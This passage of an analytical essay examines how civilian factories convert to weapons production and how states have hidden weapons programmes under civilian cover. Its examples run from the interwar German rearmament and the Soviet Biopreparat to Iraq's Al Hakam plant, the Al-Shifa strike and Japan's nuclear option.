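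The early units therefore take far longer to make than later ones. If a factory's whole workforce needs one day to make the first unit, the same number of workers needs about 33 days for the first hundred units, but only about 11 days for units 925 through 1,024. A newly converted plant starts at the slow end of this curve, while a rival that has been making similar weapons for years may be far along it.

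The cost of the shadow engines fell in about this way. Ritchie gives an average of £1,915 for the first 500 engines, £1,306 for the next 500 and £1,197 for the 500 after that. The average for the first thousand was 16 per cent below that for the first 500. If the same rate had continued, the average for all 1,500 would have been £1,455, and it was £1,473. Three figures are too few to establish a law, and these include materials and overheads as well as labour. But the car makers, who had never made the engine before 1937, were producing it by their second batch for less than Bristol's own figure of about £1,490.

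The gains depend on making the same thing. Ford's shadow factory at Manchester could concentrate on essentially one type of Merlin, and Hornby singled it out for its ability to expand. Rolls-Royce's own factory at Glasgow was larger and better equipped, but it made at least five types in 1943 and ten in 1944, and the changes took up much of its capacity. Peacetime orders for a weapon can move a plant some way along the learning curve, provided that the armed forces still want the same weapon when war comes.

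### When a conversion is a surprise

A conversion produces a surprise only if it takes less time than a rival needs to notice it, decide what to do and respond. A rival might need four months to notice, three to decide and nine to get its own measures working, such as extra air defences or a conversion of its own. After those sixteen months, it would be ready two months before an 18-month conversion finished, but fourteen months after a 2-month conversion, whose weapons would arrive before the rival had noticed anything. Better intelligence would not be enough against the 2-month conversion, because even a rival that noticed on the first day would still need twelve months to decide and respond. It would need a response prepared beforehand, such as a stockpile of its own.

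This calculation counts time from the owner's decision to convert, which favors the owner. A 2-month conversion is possible only if most of the steps are already complete, and the rival may have seen some of that work. If the rival had noticed the stored tools or the training a year before the conversion began, and had responded then, it would have been ready on the day of the order. In practice, a government may not act on such a warning because it doesn't want to spend money to counter a factory that is still making tractors.

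A new production line may make only a few dozen weapons in its first two months because the workers are still learning. Against a rival with thousands in stock, that output would come as a surprise but would not change the course of the war. Fast conversion is most dangerous when the weapon is simple enough to make in large numbers from the start, or when the civilian product is so similar to the weapon that the workers already have most of the skills they need.

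### Conversions since 2020

In the quickest recent example, factories converted to making medical equipment. In the second half of March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, General Motors began working with Ventec Life Systems, a small company that already made ventilators. They set up assembly at a General Motors electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, shipped the first machines in mid-April and completed a federal order for 30,000 by the end of August. On 30 March, Ford announced that it would use its Rawsonville parts plant to assemble a simple existing ventilator that GE Healthcare had licensed. Ford and GE finished their order for 50,000 around the end of August, nearly two months later than Ford had first hoped.

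The first ventilators took about a month and the full orders about five. Neither company converted a car assembly line. They used space in parts plants, bought many of the components, and had workers available because the pandemic had closed the car factories. The designs were ready, and ventilators contain no explosives or armour. The ventilators are good evidence that a car company can organise the assembly of a simple electrical device very quickly, but poor evidence about missiles or tanks. They may be a fair guide to weapons that are simple electrical devices, such as small commercial drones adapted for war.

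European plants have been converting more slowly. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over the train maker Alstom's factory at Görlitz in eastern Germany, to make parts for the Leopard 2 tank and other armoured vehicles. Alstom was to hand over the factory in stages until 2027, and KNDS planned to keep about half of the roughly 700 workers. KNDS mainly gains the halls and people skilled at welding large metal structures, since it already has the designs and assembles the tanks elsewhere. Early in 2025 the German arms company Rheinmetall also announced that it would turn two of its car-parts plants, in Berlin and Neuss, towards military work, with the changeover running into 2026. The Berlin plant was to make metal ammunition components and handle no explosives. Orders for the civilian products were short and neither company had reason to hurry in secret, so a government in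 an emergency would probably need less time.

Talks about conversion in the United States are further along than conversion itself. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that defence officials had met the heads of companies including General Motors and Ford and asked whether the firms could shift rapidly to defence work (Reuters, *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports*, 2026). The idea was to use the companies' staff and factory capacity (Fox Business, *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push*). Oshkosh, a machinery maker, had been talking to the Pentagon since the previous November (The Independent, *Pentagon approaches US automakers to help make weapons as wars deplete stocks*, 2026).

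The proposals that followed were mostly for parts. In September General Motors was set to supply components for Patriot missiles (Kalmowitz, 2026, *General Motors Will Build Patriot Missile Parts To Help Spread Freedom*). By late November the Pentagon was discussing motors, engines and sensors for drones with car makers and the parts supplier Magna. General Motors was considering a motor about the size of one for a riding lawn mower, according to Prokerala's *Pentagon eyes automakers for drone parts*. Chilton (2026), in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, wrote on 25 November that no drone deal had been signed and that neither General Motors nor Ford would assemble complete drones. Ford had confirmed the day before that it was also discussing military vehicles (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*).

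These talks do not yet show how long conversion takes, because the companies had mostly not agreed to do the work. Oshkosh's first conversations were already a year old by then. A rival government could have followed the rest in the newspapers, which had been covering them since April.

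## Telling civilian from military production

Anyone could follow the Pentagon's talks with the car makers in the newspapers. Rivals of a more secretive government would have to judge by what they could see of its factories and products. How much they could learn that way varies a good deal between technologies. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), tries to explain this variation and its effect on arms control. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so being dual use cannot by itself explain why states have managed to limit warships and long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

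### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- Development pathways: if the civilian and military versions need the same equipment and methods, a state can do much of the military work under a civilian label.
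- Deployment patterns: a missile in a buried silo looks different from a space rocket on a launch pad, even if the two share an engine.
- Conversion speed: a slow conversion gives outsiders longer to notice it.

Vaynman and Volpe weigh the four factors case by case, without a formula, and give each technology an overall score of high or low. On this scale Willow Run, built and equipped to make one model of bomber, would have scored high and the Leverkusen dye works low.

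A technology's integration depends on its range of uses in the armed forces and the civilian economy, and on its marginal cost, because cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but it has few civilian uses beyond setting off avalanches safely. Chemistry is the reverse, with a vast civilian industry but only a few specialised weapons.

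Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because when civilian and military uses look alike, a state must spy harder or send inspectors inside to catch a violation. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check compliance. They might learn how its power systems worked, which would help a commercial competitor. They would also learn how the country could make other military drones, which would help an enemy choose targets for bombing or sabotage. An innocent owner therefore has good reasons to keep inspectors out, so a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

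### Four combinations and 29 episodes

High and low scores on the two properties give four combinations. To test how each combination affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era, from rifles to cyber weapons. They split five of these technologies, which changed character over time, into two periods each, for a total of 29 episodes.

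| Combination | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects, with little need for extra monitoring | 2 | Agreements on weapons in orbit (before 1970) and long-range missiles (after 1970) |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreements on a narrow range of activities, with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; failed talks on early long-range rockets; nothing on early rifles or hypersonic vehicles |
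| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections | 16 | Agreements covering all 16, though in three cases only ones that victors imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" where states reject most kinds of agreement | 5 | Nothing on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones or recent space weapons; a biological weapons treaty without verification |

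Vaynman and Volpe rated 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

### Missiles, reactors, warships and drones

In the early space age, the same long-range rocket could carry a satellite or a warhead. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified intercontinental missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but it could not tell the civilian programme from the military one because they shared boosters and launch facilities. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it therefore wanted inspectors to monitor space rockets as well. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

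By about 1970, missiles and space rockets had become distinct. The United States and the Soviet Union put their missiles in hardened silos, ready to fire at short notice. Space rockets became larger, and crews still spent days preparing them on open pads at well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on their missiles in the SALT negotiations of the 1970s.

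Better spy satellites are a rival explanation. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts could already see the launch sites in 1962 and by 1971 were pointing to physical differences between the rockets themselves. That is a fair reply, but a silo in a remote region is useful evidence only to a country that can photograph it, so better satellites probably mattered too.

Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell from weapons. During the 1970s they got better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces were coming to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses were starting to use them too. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle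 was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspectors might pick up could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. An American official noted in 1967 that a government could often locate another country's nuclear plants on its own, but usually could not tell what went on inside them without inspections. Even so, many states accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in one learns very little about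 tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

Warships are hard to pass off as civilian production. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, experts despaired of controlling the manufacture of gas, but the naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They arranged no inspections, which would have exposed other ships in the same yards, and didn't need them. A battleship was large, carried guns and armour that no merchant ship had, and took a long time to build in a yard that foreign agents could watch. In both world wars navies used armed vessels disguised as merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface and ambush them, but they could hardly have hidden a battle fleet that way.

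Over about twenty years, military drones became hard to distinguish from civilian ones. In the 1980s and 1990s almost all drones were military, and large models such as the American Predator needed special bases and data links. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Small civilian drones soon became cheap, and many were similar or identical to those armies flew. By 2012 the export rules covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, and proposals to limit other kinds failed.

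### Weak points in the test

Vaynman and Volpe both scored the technologies and judged whether the outcomes fitted. They could hardly have scored them without knowing the outcomes, since anyone who knows enough to score nuclear technology also knows about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some of their judgements look inconsistent. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they group chemicals with nuclear technology, as a technology with few uses, and put biotechnology in the dead zone. Each placement fits what happened, since states accepted intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 but have no equivalent for biology. If the chemical placement is right, a very large civilian industry can tolerate inspections, at least where the weapons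 are a small military speciality and the rules protect trade secrets. That would be more hopeful than Lefebure's conclusion about the dye works. The biotechnology placement, if right, would mean that wide civilian use can be enough to prevent verification.

Motor vehicles raise a similar doubt. Fighters in many wars have mounted machine guns on Toyota pickups, and no treaty limits pickups. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of a treaty as strong support for the dead zone, but they cite no attempt to negotiate one, and it is hard to see why anyone would have tried. They were more cautious about early rifles, rating the lack of a treaty as neutral because rifles then had little military value.

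The predictions for the two middle combinations are also hard to disprove. Agreement is predicted to be difficult but possible, so the failed talks on early rockets and the successful ones on nuclear inspections both count as strong support. The 29 episodes are not all independent, because one treaty often covers several weapons. Machine guns, for example, come under almost all the same agreements as rifles. Only seven episodes fall into the two combinations where the predictions are definite.

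Vaynman and Volpe set political causes aside to isolate the effect of technology. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, points out that states most need arms control during intense rivalry or war, when trust is scarcest. War on the Rocks notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls, along with worries about commercial secrets, helped prevent verification of the Biological Weapons Convention. Politics may also partly explain what happened with drones. The United States proposed loosening the export rules in 2017 and relaxed its own application of them in 2020. An exporter might do that to win sales, even if compliance were easy to verify.

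The best answer to the political objection is to compare talks between the same governments at the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the anti-satellite talks of those years failed again. General hostility cannot explain the difference. The two governments may have wanted a missile deal more, but the American records show that officials worried about the same problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

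Whether two things can be told apart depends on the monitoring as well as the technology. An inspector with the right instrument can distinguish things that look alike in satellite images. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage, and verification relied on physical measurement. Both were weapons, so the case is not quite the same as telling civilian from military production, but it shows that close resemblance need not prevent an agreement.

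Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military is likely to be in its software, and a government that let inspectors see the software could expose many other systems. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a narrower inspection that might reduce this risk. Inspectors would examine software only to establish whether any AI in a weapon could control the functions that a treaty regulates. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with such technologies instead of what they own, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. If a state had a convertible factory, such a rule would give its rivals only as much warning as the conversion allowed.

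### Machines that can make many products

The 29 episodes cover weapons but not the factories that make them. Vaynman and Volpe briefly rated both ordinary industrial production and 3D printing as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. They excluded such technologies from the test mainly because arms control is an effort to manage weapons. Including them would also have biased the test in the theory's favor, since states have had little reason to limit machine tools, and the absence of treaties would have counted as a success for the theory. Excluding them was sensible, but it means the data provide little direct evidence about factories.

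A weapon can be easy to tell from civilian goods even when the machines that make it are not. A B-24 bomber looks nothing like a car, but a general-purpose machine tool can shape parts for either. The Allied inspectors who policed German industry after the First World War faced this problem. They were told to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant for arms, such as the lathes that bored guns. Much of the equipment could do both kinds of work, and the arms firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Germany kept most of its machine tools, so the inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which few undefeated countries would accept.

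An inspector can look for specialised tools such as gun lathes. In 2019, in work on 3D printing and nuclear programmes, Volpe asked what would happen if factories no longer needed such tools. Vaynman and Volpe say their idea of distinguishability came from that work. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital file, whereas a lathe or mill cuts it from a larger piece. To make a different part, the operator loads a different file and, if necessary, a different material. The building may contain no moulds or special tools from which an inspector could tell what has been made there.

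Volpe argued that 3D printing might not make a nuclear weapon easier to build, since countries have long been able to make parts for basic enrichment centrifuges in simple workshops. In that case, it would not affect relations between rivals. If printing did help, its effect would depend on whether outsiders could still tell a weapons programme from an energy programme. If they lost that ability completely, every new reactor project would look like a threat, and Volpe expected arms races and a greater risk of war. A partial loss would put genuine energy programmes under suspicion and make weapons programmes easier to disguise.

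The third possibility was that printing would make civilian programmes easier to recognise. Digital machines can record what they make, and some suppliers already fit them with sensors that report back for business reasons. An inspector might learn more from those records than from walking through an old-fashioned machine shop. Volpe wanted nuclear suppliers to design their systems with this in mind.

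Digital records can still be ambiguous. Volpe borrowed an example in which an inspector at a company that prints reactor fuel finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere. The company says the file is for an experiment unrelated to weapons. The company may not have printed anything, and it is unclear whether having the file breaks its country's promise not to make a bomb.

These were hypotheses with a list of signs to watch for, and at the time there was no public evidence that anyone was using 3D printing to make nuclear weapons. Using printer records to detect weapons production also depends on the owner handing over complete records, and the owner could keep one printer off the network. A full log from a plant that prints parts for many customers would contain all their designs, so relying on such logs for detection would make the disclosure problem worse.

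Volpe's question applies to any factory that can switch products by changing its software. A plant that could skip the slow work of making special tools would convert to weapons production faster and leave rivals less to observe. It would still need a finished design and a supply of explosives.

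## Weapons programmes under civilian cover

Governments disguised weapons work as civilian work long before factories could switch products by changing software. Germany did it between the world wars, the Soviet Union did it with biological weapons, and Iraq copied the idea in the 1980s. The United States attacked Sudan in 1998 and Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed civilian sites were covering weapons work, but nobody has since found good evidence that they were.

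### Germany between the wars

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, submarines and an air force, and allowed it to make arms only in factories the Allies approved. About 400 Allied officers and another 1,000 staff enforced these limits until early 1927. They could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and they made 33,381 visits, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

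The arms maker Krupp lost about 10,000 machines and other installations, and more than 800,000 gauges, dies and tools. It then chose peacetime products that would keep its workers practised in shaping metal, including padlocks, milk cans, cash registers and locomotives, and sold some of them at a loss. Gustav Krupp, who ran the firm, boasted in 1941 that this "small junk" had duped the Allied inspectors. American prosecutors quoted the boast when they opened their case against Krupp's managers in December 1947, according to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 10*.

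Krupp did make milk cans, and hid only its reason for making them. Its military asset was a skilled workforce, which inspectors could not confiscate. The evidence that Krupp planned this comes from its own papers, but the firm had reasons to exaggerate. It wrote one of these papers in 1940 to justify higher prices for its weapons, and Gustav Krupp was writing for a victorious Nazi Germany. Harvard Law School Library's *NMT Case 10* notes that the court later dropped the aggressive-war and conspiracy charges for lack of evidence.

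Krupp's artillery designers gave a different account of the inspectors in their history of the department, complaining that the inspectors and a network of informers had made even the slightest deviation from the rules impossible. They too had a stake in how the story was told, but their account would explain why Krupp moved so much of its work elsewhere. It shared gun designs with the Swedish firm Bofors, set up a dummy company in the Netherlands in 1922 to design submarines, and ran an artillery office in Berlin under the name Koch and Kienzle. Germany put its first new submarine into service three and a half months after renouncing the treaty limits in March 1935, and had twelve by October. The navy's secret history credited the foreign work for this speed.

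The cover for tanks was little more than a name. A Krupp department head wrote in 1944 that the firm had been making tanks since 1928, starting with "heavy tractors", according to the trial brief in Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*. In 1933 Krupp received its first production contract, for 135 light tanks under a code name meaning "agricultural tractor" (Tanks Encyclopedia, *German Reich (1934-1936)*). The name could disguise a tank on an invoice or in a budget, but not from anyone who saw it. The disguise was needed for only about two years, because Hitler's government broke openly with the treaty in March 1935 and was soon showing the tanks at public festivals (German History in Documents and Images, *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg (October 1, 1935)*).

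Military aircraft had better civilian cover. The Heinkel He 111 carried ten passengers for the airline Lufthansa and had a smoking lounge in the middle of the cabin. Brian Gordon, an American defence intelligence analyst, writes in *Long Term Deception* (2018) that its designers had intended that space for a bomb bay. The military version went into mass production soon after Germany announced its air force in 1935. The defence ministry also placed 120 former military pilots in Lufthansa and in "advertising squadrons". The Allies had helped by relaxing their limits on aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and in 1926 they let Germany build high-performance planes for air shows and speed records.

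Pilots learned to fight at Lipetsk in Russia, where the inspectors could not go. Officers left the army on paper before they went, and aircraft flew there as mail planes. The historian Ian Johnson, in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, puts the number of Germans who lived at Lipetsk at nearly 1,000 and has all seven German aircraft makers sending prototypes. (Military History Now's *Partners in Arms* (2021) has all but one.)

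Inside Germany, the inspectors met steady obstruction. A German liaison office warned factories before they arrived. The inspectors also wasted time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns. They paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of anything found. Sometimes they found a great deal, such as 600 hidden gun barrels at one plant in Saxony. But they had no control over military spending, which funded much of the secret work. Their last general inspection, of more than 2,000 sites, found Germany complying with 95 per cent of the terms, a figure that could not include Lipetsk. Their final report nevertheless concluded that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

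The owner of the aircraft maker Junkers exposed the Russian side of the programme. He had lost heavily on a factory near Moscow, and in December 1926 he leaked details to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story, and the German government fell. The programme had stayed secret for about four years, and it continued after the exposure. Lipetsk expanded in 1927 and closed only in 1933. Another scandal in 1928 revealed that Germany was building submarines and aircraft, and again Britain and France did nothing. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson said he was surprised by how much people had known at the time. Gordon cites one plausible explanation from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, that British officials kept their estimates of German air strength low because higher ones would have obliged them to act.

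### Biopreparat and Stepnogorsk

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans all such weapons. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a large organisation that developed them. Biopreparat looked like a civilian agency for drugs and industrial microbiology, and it did make drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, described the military side in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) and put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000, at dozens of sites. These figures come from a single, dramatic memoir, but other former staff confirmed the outline of his account, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

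An accident nearly exposed the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the government's explanation plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter only in 1994, when they showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day. The accident implicated the army but revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

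Biopreparat's cover held for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme, but they had not understood how large it was or that a civilian agency was running much of it. British and American teams visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts evaded questions and kept them out of some rooms, but Pasechnik had told the teams what to look for, and they left convinced that the work was offensive.

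The Soviet government built the plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, as reserve capacity in the early 1980s, beside a civilian microbiology plant. Ken Alibek, who ran it for several years, said it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within 220 days of an order to mobilise. In peacetime the staff tested the equipment but built up no stockpile. Soviet planners had similarly given tractor factories wartime targets for tank production in the 1930s, but the Biological Weapons Convention banned the reserve at Stepnogorsk.

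The Stepnogorsk site had bunkers and other military features that a civilian plant did not need, but an inspector would have found no weapons to count. No foreign inspector saw these features while the Soviet Union existed. American officials visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent, and the United States later paid to dismantle the plant.

### Al Hakam

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988 and made anthrax and botulinum toxin there until shortly before the Gulf War. The American-led coalition did not bomb it in 1991 because the planners did not know what it was. After the war, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's unconventional weapons, and Iraq told them that Al Hakam made protein for animal feed. The staff later made some feed and a biological pesticide there, so visitors could watch civilian production.

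The inspectors had doubts early on. The site was remote and heavily guarded for a feed factory, and its buildings stood unusually far apart, as if to limit bomb damage. None of this was proof, and Iraq always had an explanation. Iraq had more trouble explaining its purchases. By early 1995 the inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers that in the late 1980s Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraq said that hospitals needed them for diagnostic tests, but hospitals would have used a tiny fraction of that amount, and about 17 tonnes were missing.

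On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large collection of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. Iraq's first admission came more than a month before he defected, though Kamel often gets the credit for exposing Al Hakam. The plant's cover had lasted about seven years. Outsiders knew nothing of its purpose for the first three, and the feed story then withstood four years of repeated inspection. The inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996.

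### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier, killing 224 people. The Clinton administration said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical with few known uses other than making VX. Officials also cited contacts between the factory's managers and Iraqi weapons specialists, and bin Laden's investments in Sudan's military industry.

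Much of the supporting case turned out to be wrong within weeks. Officials had said that the factory sold no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers, and the United Nations had approved a contract for it to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. They also had not known that Salah Idris, a businessman, had bought the factory a few months before. The American government froze Idris's bank accounts, then released them in 1999 when he sued.

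Idris's lawyers hired Thomas Tullius, an American chemist, who found no EMPTA in samples from the site. Idris was an interested party, and his samples came from a factory that had just burned down. But the American case rested on one sample, and outsiders could not check how the agent had collected it or the laboratory had tested it. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. The *New York Times* reported in 1999 that the State Department's intelligence analysts had doubted the evidence.

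The senior officials who approved the strike continued to defend it, and nobody can prove that the chemical was never near the factory. But journalists could visit the ruins, and Sudan's government of the time has since been overthrown, yet no independent evidence of weapons work has appeared. The strike also deprived a poor country of a major source of medicine, and nobody has reliably measured how many people died as a result.

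The American government could have sent someone to tour the factory before the attack. Foreign visitors had done so, and the factory's customers knew what it sold. A tour would have corrected the belief that the factory made no medicine, which was part of the reason for suspecting it, but would not have ruled out a hidden laboratory.

### Iraq before the 2003 war

An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence concerned things that also had an innocent use. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to an ordinary artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Britain publicly named a chlorine and phenol plant near Fallujah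 as a concern. When United Nations inspectors went there in December 2002, the chlorine plant was not working.

An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq made biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, which operated from a site disguised as a seed-purification plant. Inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found a wall across the route he said the trucks had used. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

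Satellite images also misled the analysts, who took tanker trucks at suspected sites as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that some of the apparent increase in activity came from the satellites taking more pictures.

The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the four months before the invasion and found no active programme. The American and British governments took this to mean that Iraq was hiding its programmes well. This was easier to believe because inspectors had visited the Al Hakam plant for years while Iraq lied about it. But because the two governments counted a clean inspection as evidence of deception, Iraq had no way to show that it had disarmed.

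After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group had more than a thousand staff, captured documents and access to Iraqi scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. It found some shells from before 1991, but no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart weapons work once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan to do so. The idea that Iraq was hedging was thus partly true, but the claim that it was already hiding new weapons in civilian plants was false.

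### What gave the real programmes away

Uncovering the German, Soviet and Iraqi programmes took more than looking at buildings, which were most useful as evidence to people who already had reason to be suspicious. A businessman who had lost money revealed the German work in Russia, and a senior scientist revealed Biopreparat. At Al Hakam, the decisive evidence was a set of import records held by inspectors who could return and ask about them.

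In his dissertation, *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), Gordon suggests detecting a long deception by looking for the administration it requires. In 1936 Germany published a military budget of about 340 million reichsmarks and had a secret one of more than three billion, both compiled by the same office. It also had a central bureau to coordinate rearmament. Such offices need staff, who see things that satellites cannot.

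Insiders can also be wrong or lie, as Curveball did. He and Pasechnik must have seemed similar at first, since both were technical men whose stories outsiders could not easily check. But British officials questioned Pasechnik at length, and later visits to Biopreparat supported his account. American analysts mostly had to rely on German summaries of Curveball's interviews, and inspectors who checked one of his claims on site found that it was false.

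False alarms are likely even with good evidence, because few civilian plants hide weapons work. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 chemical plants do, and that an intelligence service correctly flags 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, or about 20 plants, only about one in six of the flagged plants hides weapons work. The service would need a second, independent kind of evidence before it could reasonably be confident about any one plant, and at Al-Shifa that second kind was weak.

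The Soviet Union's Biopreparat suggests that a government can employ a great many people under civilian cover, provided that few of them know what the work is for. Biopreparat had 30,000 staff and one decisive leak in fifteen years. If all of them had known the secret, that would be one leak in 450,000 person-years, but most knew only their own part. If just 300 understood enough to expose the whole programme, the rate would be one leak in 4,500 person-years, and at that rate a programme with thirty such people might stay secret for 150 years. That estimate is surely too high, because the Soviet Union watched its scientists closely and seldom let them travel.

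### Active plants and standby plants

Before the Gulf War, Al Hakam was making biological agents, and this work required materials and left records. Stepnogorsk was ready to make them but was not producing them. Krupp in the early 1920s was even further from production. Its workers could make guns again, but only once they had new machines.

A plant that has done less weapons work leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. An active plant may produce residues, waste, shipments and a stock of weapons. A standby plant produces none of these, though an inspector may notice equipment that its civilian business does not need. If the only preparation is to keep skilled people employed, there may be no physical evidence. Lefebure had seen this problem at the dye works, where a government could wait for war before making any gas.

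This also makes accusations about standby capacity hard to refute. An inspector can test whether a factory is making nerve agent today, but not whether its owner will ever want to. Before the 2003 war, American officials claimed that Iraq had actual weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group could show that this was wrong. If they had claimed only that Iraq wanted to keep the option, they would probably have been right, but their case for war would have been much weaker.

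### Deceptions that never came to light

All the programmes described here eventually came to light. The number still hidden, if any, is unknown, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often civilian cover works. Their durations are misleading too, because they leave out any deception that is still going. The record of false alarms is also incomplete, since Al-Shifa is famous because missiles hit it, while suspicions that analysts quietly dropped left no public trace.

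The best partial remedy is to look at countries where outsiders gained access to nearly everything, whether or not any deception had already failed. After defeating Germany in 1945, the Allies discovered that it had made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent they had not known existed. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 uncovered Al Hakam and a nuclear programme much larger than Western governments had believed. The forces that occupied Iraq in 2003 found no new weapons. These cases are too few to give a rate, and all of them are unusual because they involved war or defeat. They do show that a government can hide a major programme from hostile intelligence services for years, and that those services can be confident that a programme exists when it does not.

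Even full access might not reveal a standby capacity that its owner never used. Gustav Krupp said he had told only his closest circle why the firm was making milk cans. He first explained it at length in public in 1941, when Germany had rearmed and he had nothing to fear from inspectors. If Germany had stayed disarmed, he would have had little reason to mention it, and historians would probably have concluded that the arms maker had turned to milk cans because it needed the business.

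## Japan's openly held nuclear option

Japan is fairly open about its nuclear industry. The government publishes the size of the country's plutonium stock every year, international inspectors check the figures, and senior politicians have said in public that the industry would help Japan build a bomb. Japan has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire any. People who have read the same documents disagree about whether it has deliberately kept the option of building them.

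### How a power industry creates the option

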